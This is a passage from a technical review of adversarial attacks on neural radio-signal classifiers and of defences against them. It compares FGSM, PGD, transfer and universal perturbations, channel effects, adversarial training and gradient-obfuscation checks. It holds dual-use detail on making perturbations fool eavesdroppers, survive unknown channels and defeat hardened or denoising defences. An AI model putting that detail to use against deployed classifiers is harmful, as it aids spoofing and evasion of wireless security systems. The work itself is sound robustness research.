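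PGD also needs enough steps to make the correction. In the example, it reached the edge of the budget and caused an error in four steps, but needed seven to produce the target label. A PGD attack with too few steps can therefore look strong in a non-targeted test and weak in a targeted one. This may be part of the reason that targeting Device 7 took such a large perturbation in Ma and colleagues' later paper, where even the non-targeted attack did slightly worse at −30 dB than at −54 dB. Repeating the targeted attack with twice as many steps would show how much of the extra 29 dB or more is due to the network and how much to the attack's settings.

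## When the attacker does not know the exact signal, channel or model

FGSM and PGD compute a perturbation for one input and one set of weights. If the signal changes on its way to the classifier, or the classifier is not the network the attacker used, the perturbation is based on the wrong gradient.

The cost is easiest to calculate for FGM, whose perturbation has length ρ and points along the attacker's gradient, g. Let g′ be the gradient for the input and network that the attacker really faces, and θ the angle between g and g′. The loss then rises by about

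ρ‖g′‖₂ cos θ

When the perturbation is 60 degrees away from the true gradient, the loss rises half as much as it would if the two were aligned, and the attacker needs 6 dB more power to make up the difference. Beyond 90 degrees, the perturbation makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. Two unrelated directions among 256 values are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/16, so a perturbation computed for an unrelated gradient does little more than random noise. PGD's later gradients also depend on the shape of the loss around the particular input used to compute them.

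### Noise, frequency offset and timing

Flowers and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the classifier's weights but not what would happen to the signal after transmission. They added non-targeted FGSM perturbations to the transmitted signal before applying the disturbances a receiver would encounter.

The first tests added noise to single signals, with 1,000 random draws at each SNR. A BPSK example with a PSR of −10 dB fooled the classifier without noise, but at an SNR of 17 dB the classifier recovered the correct label in at least a quarter of the draws. Once the noise had half the power of the perturbation, the average difference in logits favoured the correct label. A QPSK example was just as sensitive to noise but kept its wrong label, and the 8PSK and QAM16 examples showed no such effect.

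A larger test used 10,000 trials at each SNR. With BPSK and a PSR of −8 dB, an eavesdropper with a high SNR was wrong nearly every time, but one with an SNR of 10 dB was right 20% of the time. The paper concludes that noise hurt the attack for three of the four modulations, which contradicts its earlier statement that noise did not raise accuracy for either QPSK or QAM16.

An error in estimating the carrier frequency also weakened the attack. Flowers and colleagues tested this on a network trained to tolerate offsets of up to 1% of the sample rate. Offsets in that range only slightly reduced its accuracy on clean signals, but an offset of just 0.1% raised its accuracy under attack by about 10 percentage points, at SNRs of both 10 and 20 dB. If the phase builds up over the transmission, as in their channel formula, a 0.1% offset turns it through a full circle every 1,000 samples, or about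 eight input windows. Most windows would then reach the classifier rotated by an arbitrary angle, which could explain why such a small error had this effect.

Timing mattered more. At a PSR of −12 dB, starting the classifier's window four samples late raised accuracy by 20 points, although the same shift hardly affected clean signals. Shifts of more than eight samples, the length of one symbol, did not weaken the attack significantly further. The perturbation and the signal move together in this test, so they stay aligned, but each part of the perturbation enters the network at a different position, and the fully connected layers have separate weights for each position. Flowers and colleagues consider such shifts nearly certain, because a receiver has to estimate when a transmission starts.

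They tested the frequency and timing errors separately, though a real receiver would have both at once. PGD might lose more of its effect than FGSM over the air, as an iterated attack did on printed images, but they tested only FGSM.

### Why studies disagree about the SNR

Published results conflict on whether noise helps or hurts the attacker:

| Study | When the noise enters | Held fixed | Attack as SNR rises |
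|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2023 | Apparently before the attack | PSR | Weaker |
| Lin and colleagues | Before the attack | ε | Weaker, then steady |
| Kim and colleagues | Before the attack | PNR | Weaker |
| Bao and colleagues | Unclear | ε | Stronger |
| Flowers and colleagues | After the attack | PSR | Usually stronger |

Much of the conflict can be explained by whether the noise enters the signal before or after the attacker computes the gradient. If the noise is already there, the perturbation fits the noisy signal exactly, and the noise may help the attack by moving the signal closer to a decision boundary. If the noise arrives afterwards, the classifier receives a different signal from the one the perturbation was computed for, and more noise makes the fit worse.

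The 2023 tests by Ma and colleagues probably belong to the first kind. They wrote the attacked input as x + n + v, where n is the noise they added to the recordings. They do not state that they computed the perturbation v on the noisy signal, but the rise in success at low SNR suggests that they did. If they trained the network only on the original recordings, the added noise would also have made the signals unlike its training data.

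Errors that the classifier makes without any attack can also distort comparisons of attack strength across SNRs. Suppose accuracy on clean signals is 50% at a low SNR and 95% at a high one, and an attack lowers these figures to 10% and 19%. If the attack corrects no existing errors, it changed the label of 80% of the correctly classified signals in both cases. Yet it looks stronger at low SNR when measured by the remaining accuracy or by the success rate as Ma and colleagues define it (90% against 81%). Lin and colleagues' curves include this effect, since accuracy on RML2016.10a is poor at low SNR even before an attack.

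The fixed PNR also contributes to Kim and colleagues' result, because it allows the perturbation more power relative to the signal at low SNR.

Bao and colleagues' result is harder to explain. At the same ε, their amplifier classifier was less accurate under attack at 15 dB than at 0 dB. Noise alone can't explain this, because without an attack the classifier was far more accurate at 15 dB. They argue that high-quality signals yield more powerful perturbations. They also write that noise is less likely to affect the perturbation at high SNR, which would make sense if the noise were added after the perturbation, as in Flowers and colleagues' tests.

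The training data may also have contributed. A network that has learned to classify signals at 0 dB has had to ignore random changes as strong as the signal, which may make it less sensitive to small computed changes too. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because Bao and colleagues tested 0 and 15 dB, while Ma and colleagues reported figures for spectrograms at 20 to 50 dB. A direct test would use the same network and PSR throughout, add the noise before the attack in one run and after it in another, and count only signals that the network classified correctly without the attack.

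### Bit errors at the intended receiver

A transmitter that perturbs its own signal to confuse an eavesdropper also disturbs its intended receiver. FGSM does not account for the message, so the power used for the perturbation does not help convey bits.

The damage this does depends on how far apart the symbols are. A receiver picks the wrong symbol when a disturbance pushes the signal past the midpoint between two neighbours. If every scheme has an average power of 1, the distance from a symbol to that midpoint is 1 for BPSK, 0.71 for QPSK, 0.38 for 8PSK and 0.32 for QAM16. A perturbation that causes few errors in BPSK can therefore ruin a QAM16 message.

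Flowers and colleagues measured the extra transmit power needed to keep the bit error rate the same as without an attack. BPSK at a PSR of −8 dB needed about 2 dB more, or 1.6 times the power. Reducing the eavesdropper's accuracy to zero across a wider range of SNRs took a PSR of −4 dB and about 4 dB more, or 2.5 times the power. QPSK also needed about 4 dB more, but accuracy only fell below 20%. The trade-off was best for BPSK at SNRs above 15 dB, where a PSR of −4 dB reduced accuracy to about zero with no noticeable effect on the bit error rate.

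With 8PSK and QAM16, perturbations at a PSR of −8 dB or higher caused bit errors even without noise. Getting the eavesdropper's accuracy on 8PSK below 20% would generally require error-correcting codes, which use part of the transmission to correct the errors. For QAM16, the receiver got about 16% of the bits wrong at a PSR of −4 dB and 25% at 0 dB. At those strengths the attack is counterproductive, because for the same bit error rate, the eavesdropper was less accurate on an unperturbed QAM16 signal in noise than on the perturbed one.

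Bit errors therefore limit this use of FGSM most for the schemes that carry the most bits per symbol. An attack that included the bit error rate in its objective might do better, but Flowers and colleagues leave that to later work.

### A channel the attacker has not measured

When a separate device sends the perturbation, it travels by a different path from the signal, and that path changes its strength and phase. In the simplest case, the path multiplies every complex sample of the perturbation by the same gain, a, and rotates it by the same angle, φ. The predicted effect of an FGM perturbation is then multiplied by a · cos φ. If the attacker knows nothing about φ, the rotated perturbation is as likely to help the classifier as to harm it.

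Kim and colleagues tested VT-CNN2 at an SNR of 10 dB over a harsher simulated channel, with a separate fading value for each of the 128 samples. A perturbation designed without regard to the channel barely reduced accuracy when the PNR was low. Perturbations that accounted for a known channel reduced it significantly.

Kim and colleagues simulated two receivers, each with its own channel and its own trained copy of the same network design. A perturbation designed for the first receiver's channel had no effect on the second receiver. They could fool both at once only by designing the perturbation for both channels together.

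In the same study, an attacker who knew the channel exactly but not the input did better than one who knew the input exactly but only the channel's statistical distribution. This is a useful correction to the emphasis on sample-specific perturbations, at least for channels that vary as much as the one tested.

In *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, Sinha and Soysal examined how wrong assumptions about the channel affect an attack, using the same network, dataset and SNR. An attacker with exact knowledge of the current channel did about equally well at every distance, because it could raise its transmit power to compensate. An attacker with only statistical knowledge had to guess the distance and the path-loss exponent, which sets how quickly power falls with distance.

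The guesses were a distance of 10 and an exponent of 2.7. By the usual path-loss formula, the errors they tested are large:

| True value | Received power compared with the attacker's estimate |
|---|---|
| Distance 20 instead of 10 | 8 dB lower |
| Distance 100 instead of 10 | 27 dB lower |
| Exponent 4 instead of 2.7, at distance 10 | 13 dB lower |

In all three cases the attack failed at a PNR of 0 dB or less. This is presumably the PNR the attacker planned for, since the transmit power stayed the same while the true loss changed. Much of the failure may therefore come from the perturbation arriving too weak rather than pointing in the wrong direction.

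Distances in the two studies are not comparable because Kim and colleagues' printed formula applies the path loss to the signal's amplitude, while Sinha and Soysal apply it to the power. For the same distance and exponent, Kim and colleagues' formula therefore gives twice the loss in decibels.

### An unknown network

Lin and colleagues attacked VT-CNN2 through a substitute network. They collected a small set of signals, had the target network label them, and trained a substitute of a different design on those labels. They created new signals by moving the old ones in the directions the substitute was most sensitive to, had the target label these too, and trained the substitute again. Repeating this brought the substitute's decision boundaries closer to the target's.

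The method assumes that the attacker can get labels from the target, which a receiver would not normally provide. Even with those labels, all four attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM) did less damage through the substitute than with full knowledge of VT-CNN2.

Using the substitute also changed how the attacks ranked. When the attacker had full knowledge, the iterated attacks beat FGSM by about 10 points. With the substitute, FGSM and MIM did about equally well and both beat BIM and PGD, but only at SNRs above 0 dB and with ε = 0.002 (a PSR of about −10 dB). With ε = 0.001, or at low SNR, all four performed similarly.

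This happens because the attacker's gradients come from the substitute network rather than the target. PGD keeps adjusting the perturbation to details of the substitute's loss that the target may not share. This is a form of overfitting, like a network learning the quirks of its training data. Lin and colleagues instead attribute the problem to BIM and PGD needing constant access to the target network, but the attacker can compute as many gradients as it likes on the substitute.

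The earlier invented example with one I value and one Q value can show the effect. Let its curved loss belong to the substitute, and let the target's loss have the same slopes but no curve:

substitute: L = 0.5 + 2v_I + 2v_Q − 25v_Q²

target: L = 0.35 + 2v_I + 2v_Q

As before, the label changes when the loss passes 0.693.

| Attack computed on the substitute | v_I | v_Q | Loss on substitute | Loss on target |
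|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.650 | 0.750 |
| PGD, 4 steps | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.738 | 0.650 |
| PGD, scaled up to FGSM's power | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.779 | 0.729 |

PGD changed v_Q less than it could have because of a curve that the substitute has and the target lacks. The PGD perturbation fools the substitute but not the target, while the FGSM perturbation fools only the target.

The last row suggests that differences in power could also explain FGSM's better transfer. FGSM usually has more power at equal ε, and in the example extra power alone is enough to make PGD succeed on the target. Momentum also tends to carry MIM's changes to the limit, so the two attacks that transferred best in Lin and colleagues' test probably also had the most power. A comparison at equal PSR would show how much of FGSM's advantage remains. Without one, the result is not good evidence that one step inherently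 transfers better than many.

Researchers also disagree about how closely the substitute must resemble the target. Lin and colleagues, citing earlier work, assume that the substitute's design matters little, but Kim and colleagues found that it mattered in their simulated channel. A substitute with the target's design but different training data gave an attack about as strong as one limited to statistical knowledge of the channel. At high PNR, adding one hidden layer of 256 nodes to the substitute made the attack about as weak as one that ignored the channel. Sahay and colleagues also report that how well attacks transfer varies substantially between designs.

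Targeted attacks should transfer less easily than non-targeted ones. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the signal crosses any boundary out of its true class on the target network, even if it crossed a different one on the substitute. A targeted attack must reach the region of the chosen class, and two networks can arrange their regions differently even when they agree on nearly every clean signal. A perturbed signal that falls just inside the AM-DSB region on the substitute may therefore fall in the QPSK region on the target network.

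Sahay and colleagues cite earlier work finding that targeted perturbations rarely produce the target label on another model, so they test only non-targeted black-box attacks. Lin and colleagues' transfer tests are also non-targeted, so neither study measures how often FGSM or PGD perturbations made on one signal classifier produce a chosen label on another. Pushing the signal deeper into the target region on the substitute might help. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for this, and Sahay and colleagues note that raising it makes misclassification on another network more likely, but their claim covers misclassification as any wrong class.

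### One perturbation for every packet

Ma and colleagues did not test FGSM or PGD outside the white-box setting in their 2025 paper because they consider it impractical for an attacker on a wireless link to compute a separate perturbation for each packet, as both methods require. Lin and colleagues' tests show that an attacker can compute FGSM and PGD perturbations without the target's weights, but this objection would still apply because the attacker would need to know each packet before perturbing it.

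A universal perturbation reuses one pattern for all packets. One algorithm for finding such a pattern goes through a set of sample packets and, whenever the current pattern fails to change a packet's label, adds the small DeepFool step that would change it. The algorithm keeps the total perturbation within a size limit and stops when the pattern fools the classifier on a large enough share of the samples.

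A universal perturbation, computed to work on all packets, is less effective than perturbations computed for each packet. With full knowledge of the networks and a PSR of −40 dB, FGSM and PGD fooled the LSTM and GRU networks on nearly every packet, while the universal perturbation fooled them on about 80% and 60% of packets, respectively. However, a universal perturbation can keep working for months. One computed for the convolutional network at −16 dB fooled it on 83.8% of packets recorded in August 2022, and its success rate did not drop significantly on recordings from the following December and January.

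The patterns also transferred between networks. Ma and colleagues attribute differences in transfer to differences in design, which fits the recurrent networks, since they fooled one another on 87% to 90% of packets, at or near the level where such attacks flatten out. The explanation does not fit the convolutional networks as well. A pattern from the main convolutional network fooled a smaller convolutional network on only 57.4% of packets, compared with 81.2% for the main LSTM network. Of the patterns from other networks, the one from a small GRU network worked best against the main convolutional network, at 86.8%. How easily the target is fooled may matter more than how similar it is to the substitute. Ma and colleagues do not give the power used for each pair, which could also affect the ranking.

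In the study's hardest test, the attacker had ten LoRa devices, none of them the victim's, a different type of neural network, and data from months earlier. The attacker also had to detect each packet before attacking, so it missed the start. In a separate test, this delay weakened the attack, but less than not aligning it with the packet at all, and extra power made up for much of the loss.

At a PSR of −18 dB, a pattern computed on a GRU network made the victim's convolutional network mislabel 81.7% of packets (80.5% in the paper's conclusion). Gaussian noise of the same power caused errors on only about 0.4%, so the pattern exploited something the networks had in common.

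Ma and colleagues added the pattern to stored spectrograms by computer and did not transmit it, although they present this as an attack in practical settings. Their test leaves out the channel between attacker and receiver, which was the more important unknown in Kim and colleagues' simulations. On the spectrogram's scale, the pattern had about 4,000 times as much power (36 dB more) as the FGSM and PGD perturbations that fooled the classifier on most packets in the white-box test. This is only a rough measure of how much more power an attacker needs without white-box knowledge, because the devices and the trained network were different.

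The 81.7% counts any wrong label, whether or not the attacker chose it. At high power, the universal perturbations tested by Ma and colleagues make the classifier label every packet as one device, but the attacker does not choose which. These tests therefore do not support the paper's suggestion that such perturbations could let an attacker impersonate any device.

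## Attack strength against hardened classifiers

PGD is also stronger than FGSM against classifiers trained to resist attack, at least in careful tests on images. The evidence for radio is thinner. Several studies of defended signal classifiers compute the perturbation on an undefended network, which tests only an attacker who does not know about the defence.

### Training on the worst perturbation

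Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on clean inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after an attack. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max L(x + v, y) over ‖v‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximisation inside the brackets is the non-targeted attack problem. The minimisation outside is training. In practice, each training step goes as follows:

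1. Attack the current network to get a perturbation v for each input in the batch.
2. Compute the loss on x + v with the correct label, y.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

Danskin's theorem justifies the third step. If v is the worst perturbation and the loss is smooth, the gradient at x + v shows how to reduce the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

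Using FGSM in the first step takes little compute, but when ε was large, their networks overfitted to the FGSM examples, did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. FGSM produces only one perturbation per input, so a network can reduce its training loss by learning to classify that one point correctly. In the earlier invented example with a curved loss, FGSM reached a loss of 0.650, too low to change the label, while PGD reached 0.738 elsewhere within the same budget. Training on FGSM alone favors networks with such curved losses. When ε is small, the two attacks find similar perturbations, so FGSM can be good enough for training.

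When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify clean digits. Larger networks did better.

Their hardened classifier for colour photographs shows how much the choice of test attack still matters. The last column gives its accuracy when they computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy:

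| Attack | Accuracy, attack on the classifier itself | Accuracy, attack on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | |

PGD with 20 steps reduced accuracy by 10.3 percentage points more than FGSM did. Testing only with the 7-step attack used in training would have overstated the classifier's accuracy by about 4 points.

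### Hardened modulation classifiers

Maroto and colleagues applied adversarial training to a ResNet and to the version of VT-CNN2 that Flowers and colleagues used. They trained with 7 steps of PGD and tested with 20, attacking the hardened networks directly. The test steps added up to 2.5 times ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range. The data came from RML2018.01a at all SNRs, and the very low ones keep accuracy modest even without an attack.

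| Network | Training | No attack | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 | Ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2 | PGD at −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT-CNN2 | PGD at −15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet | Ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | PGD at −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet | PGD at −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

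Training on −20 dB perturbations raised the ResNet's accuracy under an equally strong attack by 14.8 points but lowered its accuracy on clean signals by 24.7 points. On these figures, the training improves overall accuracy only if attackers perturb more than about 63% of the signals the ResNet receives. For VT-CNN2, the break-even point is about 29%. Training the ResNet on stronger perturbations, at −15 dB, gave lower accuracy in every column.

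Maroto and colleagues also added noise after the attack, at an SNR of 20 dB. At a PSR of −20 dB, the noise raised the ordinary ResNet's accuracy from 17.7% to 25.1%, but the accuracy of the ResNet trained at −20 dB rose only from 32.5% to 32.8%. Perturbations that fool the ordinary network are therefore easier to disrupt than those that fool the hardened one.

On RML2016.10a, they suggest that a PSR of −20 dB can turn QAM16 into QAM64 or the reverse, in which case no defence could recover the original label. This claim seems too strong for clean signals. Moving every symbol of a noise-free QAM64 signal to the nearest point of a QAM16 constellation with the same average power requires a PSR of about −13 dB. The claim is more plausible for noisy signals, where the two schemes already look alike.

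To see what the networks had learned, Maroto and colleagues used targeted FGSM to push signals toward the label BPSK, again at −20 dB. They trained VT-CNN2 on 16 digital schemes and plotted one BPSK signal and one QPSK signal. On the ordinary network, the perturbation moved the BPSK symbols in seemingly random directions but made the network more confident. On the hardened network, it reduced the spread of the BPSK symbols' Q values, as expected for a scheme that uses only the I axis.

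The QPSK signal also moved farther toward the BPSK points when the attack targeted the hardened network. That network still did not label it BPSK, although the ordinary network did after a smaller shift. An attacker who wants a particular label from a hardened network may therefore have to make the signal actually resemble the target scheme. Two plotted signals are too few to show how often this happens, and the accuracy table covers only non-targeted attacks. Ma and colleagues found that targeted attacks on undefended fingerprinting networks need a higher PSR than non-targeted attacks to reach the same success rate. None of the radio defence studies discussed here measures whether hardening widens that difference.

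### Defences built around FGSM

Zhang and colleagues attacked protocol and modulation classifiers, and tested their defence on the modulation classifier, VT-CNN2 with RML2016.10a. They first retrained it on equal numbers of clean and FGSM signals. Retraining with ε = 0.005 also helped against attacks with ε = 0.0025 and 0.001, because ε affects only the size of an FGSM perturbation, not its direction. However, retraining could do harm against much weaker attacks.

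The defense has two steps. A recurrent network first estimates whether the attack's ε is 0, 0.001, 0.003 or 0.005, and the receiver then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that value. The estimate was exactly right 72% of the time and within one level 96.75% of the time. At high SNR, accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.005 rose from about 10% to about 60%, which is the basis for the paper's claim to regain up to 50%. Accuracy on clean signals fell slightly, to about 76%.

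The defence was much less effective against an attack it had not been trained on. At SNRs above 0 dB, the defence trained on FGSM improved accuracy under DeepFool by only 8% compared with the original classifier. Training on DeepFool instead raised accuracy under that attack to 57%. One possible reason is that FGSM changes every value by exactly ε, a regular pattern that the first network can learn to recognise. Zhang and colleagues did not test the defence against PGD or a targeted attack.

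They also gave the attacker the original classifier, not the complete defence. An attacker who knew about both steps could look for a perturbation that makes the first network classify the signal as clean, so that the receiver sends it to the classifier that had no adversarial training.

In an earlier defence, described in *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*, Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and reconstructs it, and started the classifier's training from the compressing half. They tested the defence on BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and QAM16 signals. FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 30% or more on average, from nearly 100% at high SNR, and lowered the pre-trained classifier's accuracy much less. The defence adds nothing to the receiver after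 training, so an attack computed from the classifier's weights, like theirs, tests the whole defence.

However, pre-training made attacks harder to detect. A statistical test on the ordinary classifier's output probabilities could distinguish 50 attacked signals from 50 clean ones. On the pre-trained classifier, the same test failed for QPSK and 8PSK, with p-values of about 0.16 and 0.5.

*Targeted Adversarial Examples Against RF Deep Classifiers* tested whether defences that had worked against non-targeted FGSM also worked against the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack. It reports that the proposed defence was effective on both its three modulations and its three protocols when the attack's intensity was limited. This limit matters because a Carlini–Wagner attack normally searches for the smallest perturbation that works, however large. With a limit, a defence only needs to push that size above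 the maximum. The result shows that protection against FGSM can extend to a stronger targeted method, but it does not show that the defence makes the attacker's chosen label impossible to produce.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

FGSM and PGD can fail even when a damaging perturbation exists within the budget. Both attacks use the gradient to choose a perturbation, so a defence can block them by making the gradient zero or misleading. The classifier remains vulnerable to an attacker who finds the perturbation another way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on zero or misleading gradients.

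*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways it arises:

- **Shattered gradients:** the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker can ignore it on the backward pass, as with quantisation.
- **Stochastic gradients:** the defence changes the input or network at random, so each gradient fits only one random draw. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws.
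- **Exploding or vanishing gradients:** the defence feeds its output back into itself many times, and the gradient grows or shrinks at each pass. The attacker can replace the loop with a simpler approximation when computing the gradient.

Several checks can expose the problem. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM within the same budget, and more steps should not make it weaker. Random noise should not cause errors where a gradient attack fails. Perturbations computed on another network should do less damage than those computed on the defended one. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes the opposite result, where black-box attacks succeed and white-box attacks fail, as a strong indication of hidden gradients. Mądry and colleagues' photograph classifier passes this test, since perturbations computed on a separate copy did less damage than those computed on the classifier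 itself.

Accuracy should also collapse when the budget is very large. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier image defence with a reported accuracy of 70% under FGSM at ε = 0.7. On pixels that range from 0 to 1, any ε above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same grey, so the high accuracy meant only that FGSM had missed an obvious attack. The radio equivalent is a PSR of 0 dB with a limit on total power. The attacker can then send v = −x and cancel the signal, so no classifier should do better than guessing.

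Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual signs miss some cases, particularly for defences that inject random noise. An adaptive attack, designed for the complete defended system, is the more direct approach.

Researchers often add AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks from Croce and Hein. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it combines non-targeted Auto-PGD, a targeted version with a loss based on logit differences, a targeted search for a nearby boundary, and a black-box attack. The targeted attacks try different labels, but any wrong label counts as a successful attack when robust accuracy is measured. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models once considered reliable did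 much worse under this kind of testing. AutoAttack has to run on the complete system because it cannot adapt to omitted components.

Some radio studies assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the defended system. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* computes FGM and PGD attacks under this assumption. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) does the same and adds BIM.

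### Removing the most damaging samples

*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each part of an input contributes to the network's output. One network first detects attacks. When it finds one, the defence computes Shapley values on 330 attacked signals with known labels, finds the time positions that do the most harm on average, and deletes them from every attacked signal. It then fine-tunes the classifier on 2,000 attacked signals with those positions removed.

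Dong and colleagues report that their defence improves accuracy over the undefended network by about 25% under FGSM, 34% under PGD and 51% under BIM, on RML2016.10a at SNRs above 7 dB with ε = 0.1. They must have rescaled the data, because an ε of 0.1 on the stored values would make the perturbation about 250 times as powerful as the signal.

The iterated attacks were much weaker than their stated budgets suggest. Each took ten steps. BIM's step size grew with ε, but PGD's stayed at 0.001, from a random start of at most 0.3ε. The largest possible changes were therefore:

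| ε | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.0175 |
| 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.0250 |
| 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.030 | 0.0325 |
| 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.0400 |

At ε = 0.1, PGD's gradient steps can change any value by at most 0.01, while its random start can change it by up to 0.03. Much of the perturbation is therefore random noise, so the 34% gain is poor evidence of resistance to PGD.

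The printed algorithm also generates the attacked signals before it deletes any positions or fine-tunes the classifier, so the attacks are not adapted to the defence. An informed attacker could concentrate the perturbation on the positions that remain. Dong and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not how often an attack produced the attacker's chosen label.

### Preparing for unfamiliar attacks

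In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) try to prepare a classifier for unseen attacks and channel conditions. They mainly use meta-learning. In each round, a copy of the classifier trains briefly on signals from one attack and is then tested on other signals from the same attack. The method then updates the original classifier's weights so that this brief training works better next time. After deployment, domain adaptation trains the network to extract features that look the same in the old and new data.

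The classifiers were trained on RML2016.10a and tested on RML2018.01a, using seven modulations found in both. Without adaptation to the new dataset, accuracy under attack was 20.4% after ordinary training, 34.0% after standard adversarial training and 46.4% after meta-learning. Random guessing would score 14.3%. Domain adaptation with ten labelled signals per class raised accuracy to 60.9% for the meta-learned classifier, compared with 48.0% for the classifier given standard adversarial training.

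These figures combine FGSM, PGD, MIM, Carlini–Wagner and a universal attack, so they cannot show which method the defence stops. They also reflect both the attacks and the change of dataset, and a reader cannot separate the two effects without accuracies on clean signals from the new dataset.

The test attacks were more familiar to the classifier than the paper suggests. Owfi and colleagues combined five attack methods with 11 substitute networks and held out five of the 55 combinations for the final test. Each method appears in 11 combinations, so at least six combinations with each method remained in training. Only the data and the specific pairings of method and network were new to the classifier.

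All the perturbations came from substitute networks rather than the defended classifier. This fits the black-box threat model but leaves unknown how strong white-box attacks would be. The evaluation does not specify PGD's step size or number of steps, and it measures only overall error.

### Cleaning the signal before classification

The newest of these defences puts a denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer to recover clean signals from mixtures of signal and random noise. A setting between 0 and 1 represents how clean the input is assumed to be. Lower values remove more of the perturbation but also more of the signal. The main comparison uses 0.85.

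On 24 modulation schemes at an SNR of 10 dB, the defended system had an accuracy of 70.0% on clean signals. Under PGD, accuracy was 42.3% at ε = 0.1 and 37.1% at ε = 0.2. Liu and colleagues do not give the undefended classifier's accuracy under these attacks and did not test FGSM. They report that the denoiser gave a relative improvement of at least 20.58% over adversarial training under PGD, which works out to at least about 6 percentage points. The denoiser took 1.21 GPU-hours to train, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training.

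PGD took ten steps of ε/4, enough to cross the allowed range, though they did not test whether more steps would strengthen it. They do not state whether the attacks accounted for the denoiser, and three of their results suggest that the attacks targeted the classifier alone:

- **AutoAttack was weaker than PGD.** At ε = 0.1 it left an accuracy of 46.7%, although its combination of methods should make it at least as strong as ordinary PGD on the system it attacks. Its own limit of ten iterations may be part of the reason.
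- **Attacks that seek small perturbations did little.** At their strongest settings, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner left accuracies of 60.1% and 61.3%. Both aim to move a signal only just past a boundary, so if that boundary belonged to the classifier alone, slight denoising could move the signal back.
- **MIM did the most damage of the iterated attacks.** It left 34.6% at ε = 0.1. MIM was also among the attacks that transferred best between networks in Lin and colleagues' tests.

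An attack on the complete system would be easy to run. The denoiser is differentiable and processes each signal in a single pass, so PGD can backpropagate through it to the I/Q samples. The test could also be used to measure how often a targeted attack produces the attacker's chosen label, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.
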